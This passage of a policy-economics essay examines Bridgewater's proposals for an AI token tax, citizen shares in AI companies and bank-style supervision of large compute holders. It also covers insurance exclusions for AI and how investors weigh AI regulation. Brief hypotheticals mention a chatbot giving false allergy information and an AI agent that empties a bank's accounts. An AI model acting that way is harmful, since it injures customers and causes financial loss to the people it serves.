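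The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel, arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses". This definition is broad enough that if a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and she ends up in hospital, the restaurant's insurer might refuse to pay.

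Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, cites McKinsey's finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI, so an insurance exclusion for AI could affect almost any business. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what these exclusions cover. For example, a court might have to decide whether an injury arose from AI if an employee read a chatbot's answer and repeated it to a customer.

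Insurers choose whether to use the ISO wording. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that they have moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. But *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation read insurers' filings with American regulators and found that most still took no position on AI. A policy that doesn't mention AI may pay for an AI accident, but neither the insurer nor the customer can be sure until there is a claim. The law firm Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when older policies didn't mention hacking. Insurers later excluded hacking from those policies and sold separate cover for it.

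Insurers have trouble saying which policy should pay for an AI-related loss. The insurer AXA XL says different policies apply to each of four cases: a payment fraud using a faked voice or video, a data breach, a faulty AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, drew up a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy, and left all 66 squares blank for insurers to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

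Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She also says standard security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Her new company sells insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she gains if they think their current methods are inadequate.

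Businesses can still buy several kinds of cover:

- **General liability policies without an AI exclusion:** these may pay for an injury caused by AI, though the insurer can add an exclusion at the next renewal.
- **Cyber policies:** these generally cover break-ins, including by criminals who use AI. It is less clear what happens when a company's own AI agent does the damage without anyone hacking it, and insurers are adapting their wording, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports.
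- **Dedicated AI policies:** Munich Re has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 for losses caused by AI errors.

None of these offers much protection against the attack that Bridgewater fears. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the telephone network.

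Insurers avoid such disasters largely because everyone would claim at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $140 million. If the customers all depend on the same AI model and would all suffer the loss together if it failed, the insurer can still expect to pay an average of $100 million a year, but it has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. If keeping $10 billion available costs 5% a year, the insurer has to collect another $500 million in annual premiums, five times the expected losses.

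The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that insurers think an AI catastrophe is likely. An insurer could be confident that the chance of a catastrophe was only 1% and still refuse to cover it. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 2001, and in 2002 the US Congress agreed to pay part of the largest losses so that insurers would offer that coverage again.

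## Whether an AI usage tax, citizen shareholding and bank-style supervision would work

Bridgewater wants the government to prepare for AI's effects earlier than it did for terrorism losses, which Congress agreed to share only after insurers had stopped covering them. It proposes a tax on AI tokens, shares for every citizen and stricter supervision of the companies that hold the most computing capacity. The tax could raise a great deal of money but would save few jobs. The shares would spread wealth, but too slowly to help someone who has just lost a salary. Supervision could reduce the risk of accidents, but a threshold of 5% of computing capacity would miss some companies that can build dangerous models.

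### What a 35% tax would raise

Bridgewater estimates that a 35% token tax could raise "as much as $600bn by 2030", Hedgeweek reported. That could mean $600 billion in 2030 alone or the total collected by then, and the account in *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* is equally ambiguous. If the tax started in 2027 and raised $600 billion over four years, it would bring in an average of $150 billion a year from about $430 billion of AI spending. If $600 billion is a yearly sum, taxable spending would have to reach

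$600 billion ÷ 0.35 ≈ $1.7 trillion a year

That is more than twice what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. The tax would raise more than the federal corporate income tax, which brought in about $530 billion in fiscal 2024.

Such spending is possible if the AI boom continues. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses more than $10 trillion of AI capital spending by the end of the decade. Recovering $10 trillion over five years would take $2 trillion a year, before any profit. The larger reading of Bridgewater's estimate therefore assumes that AI will attract roughly as many customers as its investors hope. If it doesn't, the tax will raise much less, but AI will probably have replaced fewer workers too.

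Revenue also depends on how customers react to higher prices. Suppose AI companies pass on the whole tax, so a $100 service now costs $135. If demand falls in proportion, customers spend the same total as before but get only 74% as much AI (1 ÷ 1.35). Taxable spending drops from $1.7 trillion to $1.27 trillion, and the tax raises about $440 billion. The table shows results for other price elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds to price.

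| Customers' response | Elasticity | Fall in AI use | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | $600 billion |
| Weak | 0.5 | 14% | $520 billion |
| In proportion to price | 1 | 26% | $440 billion |
| Strong | 2 | 45% | $330 billion |

Bridgewater may already have allowed for a fall in demand. If so, with an elasticity of 1, annual spending without the tax would have to be $2.3 trillion for the tax to raise $600 billion.

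### How to measure AI use

AI companies already count tokens to bill business customers, so the tax could work much like a sales tax on an invoice. But the government would have to choose between a fixed charge per token and a percentage of the price. A charge of $1 per million input tokens would have added 3% to the price of GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40% to the price of GPT-4o about 18 months later. Tokens also have no standard size, so a company that redesigned its model to use longer tokens could owe less under a per-token tax while processing the same amount of text.

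A percentage tax avoids both problems but requires a price, and a lot of AI has no price of its own. A company can fund a free chatbot with advertising, Microsoft can include AI in an office subscription, and Meta can use its own models to choose which advertisements people see. The tax office would have to estimate what each service would have cost if sold separately.

Auditors could check a seller's figures by posing as ordinary customers, sending text of known length and comparing the bill with their own count. This would catch false counts but not unreported sales, and it works less well when a model writes long reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. If a company's records looked unreliable, the tax office could charge it a standard amount based on similar companies, which would give the company a reason to keep better records. Inspectors could also examine servers and logs,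 although companies would worry about their trade secrets.

The government could tax AI where the customer is, as the European Union does with value-added tax on digital services. Moving a data centre from Texas to Canada would then not reduce the tax. A multinational might still avoid it by having a foreign subsidiary buy the AI and send the results to its New York office.

Open models are the hardest to tax because a company can download one and run it on its own chips, which leaves no bill to tax. Suppose a bank pays $10 million a year for AI and could run an open model itself for $12 million. A 35% tax would raise its bill to $13.5 million, so it would switch to the open model. The bank would then spend $2 million more than it did before the tax, and the government would collect nothing. Critics who doubt that governments can meter AI use have a good point about companies that run AI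 for themselves, but they are too pessimistic about sales by large AI companies.

A tax on computing power would cover much of that private use, since large data centres are hard to hide. It would also fall on the training of new models, and perhaps on weather forecasting and other scientific work that uses the same chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes such a tax. Its paper *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots, and notes that supporters want the tax both to slow AI's rise and to make up for lost wage taxes.

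### Raising money or slowing AI down

Those two aims conflict, because the more the tax reduces AI use, the less money it raises. If the 35% tax reduced AI use by 45%, it would raise only a little more than half of the $600 billion.

For most jobs, the tax wouldn't change an employer's decision. A $60,000 employee costs $64,590 with payroll tax, so the tax would make the employee cheaper than AI only if the AI service cost between about $47,800 and $64,590 before the tax. In CitriniResearch's memo, an AI agent costs $2,400 a year, and the tax would add only $840.

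However, Bridgewater's argument about equal treatment doesn't depend on the tax slowing AI down. The roughly $14,000 the federal government collects on the $60,000 employee is 22% of what she costs her employer. For a single person earning $180,000, it collects about 31%. When a company pays $135 for AI, including $35 in token tax, the government's share is 26%. So a 35% tax is much closer to the existing tax on labour than it sounds. But the comparison leaves out the taxes AI companies pay on profits and their staff pay on salaries, so the total tax on AI would be more than 26%.

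Many economists would still prefer to tax profits or consumer spending. Businesses use AI to make other things, so taxing it discourages useful work along with harmful uses. A hospital that used AI to find more tumours would pay 35% extra even if no radiologist lost a job. Under a value-added tax, businesses generally get back the tax on what they buy, so only the final customer bears it. A token tax with no such refund would also disadvantage American companies against foreign rivals that pay no similar tax.

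*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes the public's concerns about AI as a "sprawling collection of different problems", including damage to the environment and to families' economic security. A single token tax could help pay to address some of these problems, but it would charge a hospital the same rate as a company that replaced its whole call centre with AI.

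Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested measures aimed more directly at jobs. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he proposed tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If a worker went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one, insurance that covered half the difference would pay $10,000 a year. The tax incentives could be expensive, because the government would also pay employers that had never planned layoffs.

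### What people would get from the shares

If the tax raised $600 billion a year, each of about 270 million American adults would get roughly $2,200 of shares annually. At a dividend of 1%, which is more than many technology companies pay, the first year's shares would provide $22 a year. After ten years of contributions and 7% annual growth, each person would have about $30,000. That would be substantial savings for a poor family, but it would not replace a salary.

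Cash can go to the people who need it most. Alap Shah's warning that 5% of white-collar workers could lose their jobs implies about four million job losses, and $600 billion split among those people would give each of them $150,000. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a token tax to pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Amodei favours a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax.

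Unlike cash, shares gain value if AI companies take over much of the economy. Someone who lost her job to those companies would own a small part of them. But this protection fails if AI shares and jobs collapse together, as they do in CitriniResearch's memo. Even without mass layoffs, anyone who received $2,200 of Nvidia shares at their October peak would have had about $1,150 left six weeks later. A fund that held the whole market would be safer but would give people a smaller stake in AI.

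Alaska's experience supports Jensen's argument that politicians would have less control over shares than over cash. A fund built from oil money pays every Alaska resident a yearly dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, to help with the state's budget. This would have been harder if residents had owned the fund's shares themselves.

In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and company managers and investment funds built up large holdings. Bridgewater's plan could have the same result unless the law stopped people from selling their shares immediately.

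A smaller US scheme already locks up the money. Under a 2025 law, children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 from the government, which is invested in index funds and generally can't be withdrawn before they turn 18. The government therefore has a working way to buy shares for millions of people, but has tried it only for long-term savings.

### Other plans for public ownership

OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have each supported some form of public stake in AI.

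| Plan | How the public would get a stake | What people would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | The government buys shares with money from a token tax | Their own shares |
| OpenAI | A public wealth fund invests in growth driven by AI | Payments from the fund |
| Sanders | AI companies hand over half their stock | Payments from the fund, which also votes its shares |
| Trump | AI companies agree to offer stakes | Undecided |

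OpenAI set out its plan in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the company also proposed taxes on robots and help for workers that would start automatically. Altman described the paper as a starting point.

Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in shares, on any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The shares would go into a fund that pays out 5% a year. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run it. If Anthropic is worth $1.45 trillion, roughly what investors have suggested, half of it would be worth $725 billion. A 5% payout would then give each American about $105 a year from that company alone. Companies that build AI often pay no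 dividends, so the fund might have to sell some shares to cover the payout.

The $200 million threshold gives companies just below it a reason to avoid more AI sales. A company with $199 million in AI revenue would have to give up half its stock if it sold another $1 million. Half of any shares a company later issued, including to employees, would also go to the government, which would make it much harder to raise money for data centres. Existing owners would receive nothing in return, whereas Bridgewater's plan would pay them the market price.

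Supporters of Sanders's bill care as much about power over AI companies as about income from them. The fund would have votes and seats on company boards, Fortune (2026) reported. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked the plan as nationalisation. In an essay published by LPE Project, scholars who say the bill uses their idea warned that "corrupt backroom deals" could follow if the bill fails. Voluntary stakes make such deals more likely, because an AI company could offer shares in the hope of a contract or milder rules. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Debatable* that Trump has already taken government stakes in several companies linked to national security.

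Michael Bloomberg, founder of the media company Bloomberg, thinks government ownership would lead to "cronyism". He argued in July that it would turn Washington from a regulator into a profit-seeking investor, according to Fortune (2026). If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, a public fund with $1 trillion of their shares would lose $100 billion. That prospect would give officials who depend on the fund's payments a reason to oppose the rule.

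Bridgewater's plan reduces this problem because citizens, not officials, would own the shares. But voters with $30,000 each in AI shares would lose $3,000 and might still punish politicians who supported the rule. As Bloomberg also said, Americans can buy shares themselves once AI companies go public, but people without savings can't buy many.

Norway is the usual model for a public fund. Its sovereign wealth fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. But Norway invests surplus oil money, while the US government spends more than it collects. Economists on the left and the right have warned that an American fund would mean more borrowing. Even if a tax on AI tokens paid for the fund, Congress could use that money to reduce the deficit instead. At an interest rate of 4.3%, spending $600 billion on shares would cost the government about $26 billion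 a year in avoidable interest. Citizens would gain on average if the shares earned more than that, but they would bear the risk that the shares earned less.

None of these plans would do much for people outside the United States. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* raises concerns about international inequality under both Trump's and Sanders's ideas. If an American AI model replaced a call-centre worker in Manila, she would get none of the gains shared among Americans.

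### Would public buying enrich existing shareholders?

Critics of Bridgewater's plan ask whether buying AI shares would be another form of public support for the industry. A large new buyer would push up the price of shares that investors already own, but the token tax would push prices down, probably by much more.

Suppose the tax raises $440 billion a year and AI companies are worth $20 trillion. The first year's revenue could buy the government about 2.2% of their shares. If buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by 1%, existing shareholders gain about $440 billion on paper. If each 1% bought raises the price by only 0.2%, they gain less than $90 billion. Economists disagree widely about how strong this effect is and how long it lasts.

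With an elasticity of 1, the tax would also cost AI companies about $440 billion a year in sales. If 40 cents of each dollar of those sales would have been profit, their profits would fall by $176 billion a year. At a valuation of 20 times annual profit, the companies would lose about $3.5 trillion in value. Five years of share purchases, even at the higher estimate, would offset only $2.2 trillion of that loss.

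The objection is therefore weak against the tax and the purchases together, but strong against the purchases alone. If Congress dropped the tax and borrowed the money to buy shares, investors would get the higher share prices without the lower profits. Even with the tax, some investors could gain, such as those who own a company whose customers are mostly abroad and don't pay it. The government could limit favouritism by buying shares in every eligible company in proportion to its size, on a fixed schedule, but traders could anticipate the purchases, buy first and sell to the government at a higher price.

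### How regulators supervise the largest banks

Jensen's third proposal borrows from the rules for systemically important banks. Under international standards, regulators score each large bank on its size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other financial firms and how hard its services would be to replace. A bank joins the global list if its share of worldwide activity, averaged across these measures, is at least 1.3%. About 30 banks are on the list, eight of them American.

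These banks have to raise more of their money from shareholders, who absorb the losses if loans go bad. The international surcharge is 1% to 3.5% of a bank's assets, with safer assets counting for less. A bank with $1 trillion of assets on this measure and a 2% surcharge needs an extra $20 billion from shareholders. American regulators also calculate the surcharge with a second formula and apply the higher result. Because the surcharge rises with a bank's score, it gives banks a reason not to grow larger.

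Large American banks also take stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates their losses in a hypothetical recession. The biggest write "living wills", which explain how they could fail without causing other companies to fail. Bank examiners have the right to see internal records and question staff, and many work on site at the largest banks year-round.

For financial companies that are not banks, the decision depends more on judgement. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can place such a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote. In 2014 it chose MetLife, an insurer with about $900 billion in assets. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision. She found that the council had broken with its own guidance by not considering how likely MetLife was to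 get into financial trouble, and that it had ignored what the decision would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by that October the council had released the other three companies it had chosen from Federal Reserve supervision.

A fixed 5% threshold in a new law would avoid some of MetLife's objections, because regulators wouldn't have to prove that each company was dangerous. Congress would need to pass such a law, since the council can choose only companies that do at least 85% of their business in finance for supervision. The European Union went further in November 2025, when its financial regulators put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a list of suppliers important enough to banks to need direct oversight. That oversight covers outages and security, not how AI models behave.

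### Which AI companies would pass 5%

No official register lists who holds the world's AI chips, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly each hold more than 5%. Meta plans to spend the least of the four in 2026, at about $140 billion. If that were only 5% of the world's data-centre spending, the total would be $2.8 trillion, nearly four times what the four companies together plan to spend. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, since Amazon's total includes warehouses, but the margin is very large. It is less clear whether Oracle, which rents out data centres, and Elon Musk's xAI pass 5%.

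OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from other companies. If the rule counted only the owner of each chip, it might cover Microsoft for its data centres but not the lab whose models run there. If it counted both owners and tenants, both labs might qualify, and probably will eventually. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, expects them to control most of the world's usable computing capacity by 2028 because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else.

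The 5% threshold addresses Jensen's worry about concentrated power better than his worry about accidents. A company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ computing operations, the level in California's AI law, in about 29 days. Nvidia has sold millions of comparable or better chips, so 100,000 H100s are far less than 5% of the world's capacity, and the company could build a dangerous model without facing the stricter rules. The threshold also allows more computing as the industry grows, because 5% of the capacity in 2029 may do far more than 5% did in 2026.

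杨 reported in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源* that Jensen has two further ideas. One is that every AI model entering the American market should meet regulatory standards. That would cover small labs and Chinese companies, so it would do more to prevent accidents than the 5% threshold. But it would be much harder to enforce against a free model that anyone can download.

He would also accept a limit on how much computing capacity one company can hold, similar to the limits on traders' positions in some financial markets. American banks face a similar limit, as one generally can't buy another if the purchase would give it more than 10% of the country's deposits. But the law makes an exception for failing banks, and in 2023 regulators sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. A government that depended on one AI company for defence might be just as willing to make exceptions.

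A firm limit on capacity would force the largest companies to stop adding capacity or sell some of it. That would reduce their power, but it could also leave more labs of similar size racing to release the best model, each with less time for safety tests.

### What carries over from banks

Extra money from shareholders protects a bank's depositors when loans go bad, but it would be much less useful in AI because it can't stop a model from helping someone make a virus. It could pay victims of a smaller accident, and it would help if an AI company had borrowed too much to build data centres and its failure threatened its lenders.

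Stress tests are easier to adapt. Regulators could have a lab show what would happen if criminals stole its best model, or ask how long hospitals could operate if its service went down for a week. A living will could explain how customers would move to another supplier and who would have the authority to shut a model off. But bank stress tests draw on a long history of recessions, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

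Regular interviews with lab staff resemble the work of bank examiners. Suppose ten employees know about an alarming test result, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an interviewer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The real chance may be much lower, because colleagues often have the same boss and own stock in the same company. Interviewers would need to speak to staff privately, and the law would have to protect people who answered honestly. Obstructing a bank examination is already a crime, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI labs. The government would also need interviewers who understand the models, and it would compete for them with labs that pay far more.

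Supervisors may fail to act even when they have good information. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion at which many of the strictest rules apply automatically. An AI lab just under the 5% threshold could be in the same position. Officials who learned in an interview that the lab's next model was dangerous would also need the legal power to delay its release, and bank-style supervision would include that power only if Congress wrote it into the law.

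## Which investors gain from regulation and which lose

Strict supervision or a token tax would reduce AI companies' profits, and their shareholders would bear part of the cost. Shareholders might also gain, because a rule that prevents a disaster protects everything else they own. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much of an investor's money is in AI.

### How long a rule takes to pay for itself

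Suppose a safety rule permanently removes a fraction *c* of AI companies' value, and an investor has a fraction *a* of its portfolio in them. The rule costs the investor *a* × *c* of the portfolio, once. It also lowers the yearly chance of a market-wide loss *L* by *d*, which saves *d* × *L* of the portfolio in an average year. If the investor values later gains as much as earlier ones, the rule pays for itself after

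*a* × *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*) years

Investors could judge the same rule very differently. As an illustration, a rule might lower AI companies' value by 10% but cut the yearly chance of a lasting 30% fall in the market from 5% to 3%. For a portfolio that tracks the market, the lower risk would save an expected 0.6% of its value a year (2% × 30%).

| Portfolio | Share in AI companies | One-off cost | Years until the rule pays |
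|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outside AI | 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| S&P 500 fund, late 2022 | 25% | 2.5% | 4.2 |
| Heavily invested in AI | 35% | 3.5% | 5.8 |
| S&P 500 fund, October 2026 | 49% | 4.9% | 8.2 |
| AI companies only | 100% | 10% | 16.7 |

Someone who bought an S&P 500 fund in late 2022 and still holds it would now wait about twice as long to gain financially from the same rule. Diversified investors therefore have less financial reason to support AI regulation when the market is concentrated in AI, even if they worry about accidents as much as before. Energy companies make up less than 5% of the index, so investors would gain from a similar rule for those companies within ten months. This is one reason universal-owner theory suits climate change better than AI.

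An investor who prefers earlier gains has to wait longer. If each year's saving is worth 5% less than the previous year's, the wait grows from about six years to seven for an investor with 35% in AI, and from 17 years to more than 30 for the AI-only fund.

The formula probably understates how much investors concentrated in AI would gain from the rule, because an AI disaster would hit AI companies hardest. Customers might leave, and Congress might pass much harsher laws. If AI shares fell by 60% and all others by 20%, the rule would pay off after about two years for an investor with 10% in AI, five for one with 35%, six for the October index fund and eight for the AI-only fund. The order stays the same, but the gap between them is much narrower.

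The type of rule matters even more. Complying with the three state laws on frontier models might cost a lab $15 million a year, on the rough estimate used earlier for lawyers, engineers and an audit. If the lab is valued at 20 times its annual profit, that would reduce its value by $300 million. For a company worth $1.45 trillion, as Anthropic may be, this is 0.02% of its value. A fund that owned only such companies would break even in about seven years if the laws lowered the yearly chance of the 30% fall by 0.01 percentage points. Almost any investor in large labs could accept that, so investors who fight such laws are more likely to fear for smaller companies or to expect that a mild law will lead to a strict one.

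A token tax, by contrast, could cost AI companies a sixth of their value or more, and it would do little to prevent accidents, so *d* would be close to zero. An investor could still favour it to help people who lose their jobs or to prevent a political backlash.

Investors know least about *d*, the reduction in the yearly chance of disaster. If the 10% rule lowered that chance by 0.2 percentage points instead of two, a portfolio with 35% in AI would need 58 years to recover the cost. Two investors with identical portfolios can therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions about a rule.

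### Short horizons and one-sided pay

Few fund managers can wait six years for a rule to pay off. A rule that cuts the annual risk by two percentage points has about a one in ten chance of making a difference within five years. Otherwise, the manager bears the cost of the rule and sees no benefit in that time. Hedge fund clients may not accept this, since they can often withdraw their money every quarter. A pension fund that will be paying benefits in 2080 has good reason to wait, although the people who run it may change jobs long before then.

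Venture capital firms share in their funds' profits but not in their losses. Consider a $1 billion fund that could end up with $1.5 billion for certain, or take an even chance of $3 billion or nothing. Both options are worth $1.5 billion on average. If the firm takes 20% of the profit, the certain result earns it $100 million. The gamble earns it $400 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $200 million on average, and the extra $100 million comes from its clients. A rule that prevents the worst outcomes but also some of the best ones will therefore look less attractive to the firm than to the pension funds whose money it invests.

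A hedge fund's interest in regulation depends on its positions, and its *a* can be negative. If it has sold borrowed AI shares worth 20% of its capital, a rule that lowers their price by 10% immediately earns it 2% of its capital. If it also owns options that pay out in a crash, it would profit from the disaster that lawmakers want to prevent. The alarm over CitriniResearch's story helped Alap Shah's bets against other companies, but the windfall tax he favoured could hurt the chipmakers he owned.

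### Harm the market never counts

Every version of the formula leaves out people who own nothing. Covid killed more than a million Americans. The S&P 500 fell by 34% in about five weeks in early 2020, but was above its previous peak by August. An investor who held on had almost no lasting loss, so a rule that could have prevented the pandemic would have looked almost worthless. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they write safety rules, which puts the cost of a million deaths at more than $10 trillion.

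Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that companies that build AI do not bear the harm when it is spread thinly across society, as with damage to political institutions, so they have limited reason to install adequate safeguards. He thinks market forces are unlikely to deal with these risks. Diversified shareholders help only when the harm reaches other companies they own.

The economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should spend to reduce the danger that AI ends humanity. He uses covid as a guide, since it showed how much people would give up to avoid deaths. His approach is a much better basis for a government's decision than the formula above, which is useful mainly for predicting what investors will want.

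### What Bridgewater told its clients

Bridgewater is a good test case for these incentives. On 27 July 2026, Reuters reported that the firm's three co-chief investment officers, Bob Prince, Greg Jensen and Karen Karniol-Tambour, had warned clients that regulation could destabilise spending on AI. Eight days later, Jensen and Nir Bar Dea published their call for immediate government action.

The condensed letter in Bridgewater's *From Our CIOs* (2026) is more favorable to regulation than the Reuters headline points suggest. In it, Prince, Jensen and Karniol-Tambour call government engagement "crucial" if AI is to advance safely. Reuters wrote that this engagement could slow AI's adoption and progress, but the letter mentions slower adoption and progress directly after "harmful outcomes", so the phrase most naturally describes the effect of those outcomes. On this reading, regulation can help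 prevent accidents that would slow AI down.

They warn that rules could make AI investment less profitable or less certain. They also think the boom could survive higher interest rates or a moderate fall in share prices, but that disappointing scientific progress or AI regulation could do more damage.

The two statements are consistent. The letter describes how regulation could affect clients' money, and the policy paper recommends government action. In the terms of the formula, the letter is mostly about *c* and the paper mostly about *d* and *L*. An investor can expect regulation to reduce its profits and still support it. The statements would conflict if Bridgewater had told clients that regulation was unnecessary, or told the public that it would cost investors nothing. On a call on 28 July, Jensen both made the case for regulation and named it as a threat to the labs' revenue.

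The letter is harder to reconcile with the kind of regulation Bridgewater proposed a week later. In it, the three investment chiefs warn that an uneven economy makes "radical policies that cause market disruption" more likely. Many owners of AI shares would consider a 35% token tax such a policy. Bridgewater could answer that a tax Congress plans carefully would disrupt markets less than one it rushes through after mass layoffs, and that may well be right. Still, a client who read only the letter might not have expected the firm to propose such a large tax.

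### Holdings, clients and an AI-run fund

Jensen invested early in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社 that appeared on 东方财富网. The agency gave no amounts, but if Anthropic is worth $1.45 trillion, even a 0.01% stake is worth $145 million. A rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the owner of that stake $14.5 million.

However, a stake in a leading lab can also be a reason to support regulation. A large lab can afford compliance staff more easily than a small rival, and Anthropic itself has paid for a campaign for stronger safeguards. So the stakes alone are weak evidence of Jensen's motives, and the specific rules he supports matter much more.

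Bridgewater also sells AI-driven investing. It describes AIA Labs as a group that aims to use AI to "generate returns in the market". Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the firm was opening a fund of about $2 billion that would use machine learning to make most of its decisions. Jensen also oversees Pure Alpha, the firm's best-known strategy, which combines AI with human investors. In September 2026 he said that human intuition still carried more weight in Pure Alpha and performed better, but that in a few years AI might clearly outperform all of Bridgewater's human investors combined, 东方财富网 reported.

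This gives the firm an interest in fast progress, since better models could make its funds more profitable. It also gives the firm an interest in being seen as an authority on AI, whatever happens to the technology.

The firms' clients, mainly large institutions, could also lose money. For a $50 billion pension fund with 11% of its money in AI shares, a tax that lowered their value by 17.5% would cost about $960 million. Some clients may accept that loss in return for a more stable society, but others may not have expected their hedge fund to argue for such a tax. Public clients can withdraw billions over a manager's political positions, as Texas did with BlackRock.

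Bridgewater acknowledges some of these conflicts in its standard disclosures. It says that its positions "may, and often will" differ from the conclusions in its research, and that it pays the people who write the research partly according to the firm's revenues. But readers cannot tell from these general warnings whether the firm would gain or lose from a particular rule.

American law has long treated undisclosed interests of this kind as serious. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against an investment adviser that bought shares, recommended them to its clients and sold them when the price rose. The adviser had to disclose the practice even if it believed its own recommendations, because clients needed to know about its interest. There is no evidence that Bridgewater has done anything similar with its policy papers.

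### Four explanations for the calls

Bridgewater might be calling for regulation because it is alarmed, wants to protect its investments, wants to advertise its knowledge of AI, or wants rules that investors can plan around. It could have several of these motives at once, but they lead to different expectations about what the firm will do.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
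| Sincere alarm | Support for rules that cost the firm a lot, and the same warnings in private as in public |
| Protecting holdings | Large AI positions, and support only for rules that help those positions |
| Marketing | A campaign tied to the firm's products that stops when publicity does |
| Predictable rules | Support for any clear and lasting rule, and opposition to giving officials much discretion |

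There is fairly good evidence that Jensen's alarm is sincere. He wrote in Bridgewater's *Is an AI Bubble Ahead of Us or Behind Us* (2024) that he had been involved with machine-learning researchers for ten years, and he has supported charities that work on AI safety. In September 2026 he went further than the policy paper's main proposals. According to 东方财富网, he said that slowing the industry might be the best strategy and suggested making developers or companies liable for crimes their AI programs commit. Under such a rule, a lab whose AI agent emptied a bank's accounts of $50 million might owe the bank that money. This could be very expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs he backed early.

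His private and public warnings also roughly match. In June, Jensen told clients that the sectors most vulnerable to AI employed about 15% of American workers. In September, he said publicly that 14% of jobs would change fundamentally within three years. These are not the same forecast, because the first figure covers everyone in sectors whose revenue AI threatens, and the second covers changed jobs in any sector. Still, he does not seem to be warning the public of a jobs disaster that he plays down to clients. On cyberattacks, the firm says it manages money on the basis of its one-in-three forecast, which would be costly if it did not believe the forecast.

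It is harder to judge whether Bridgewater is acting to benefit its own holdings. HedgeCo.Net reported that observers quoted by the New York Post said smoother, less contested adoption of AI could help the firm's investments. Less contested adoption would also reduce the risk of the populist backlash Jensen had warned about.

Moderate rules can be good insurance against that threat. Suppose there is a 20% chance that angry voters bring about laws that cut AI companies' value by 40%, an average loss of 8%. If a moderate rule costs the companies 5% of their value but reduces the chance of those laws to 5%, the average loss is 7%, made up of the 5% cost and a remaining 2% from the risk of harsher laws. Even a fund that owned only AI shares would be slightly better off with the rule.

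But the token tax is a poor way to insure against that backlash. It would cost 17.5%, before counting any gain from the state's share purchases, so it would have to reduce the chance of the backlash by 44 percentage points to break even. An investor who cared only about protecting AI holdings would surely prefer something cheaper, such as retraining programmes funded by others.

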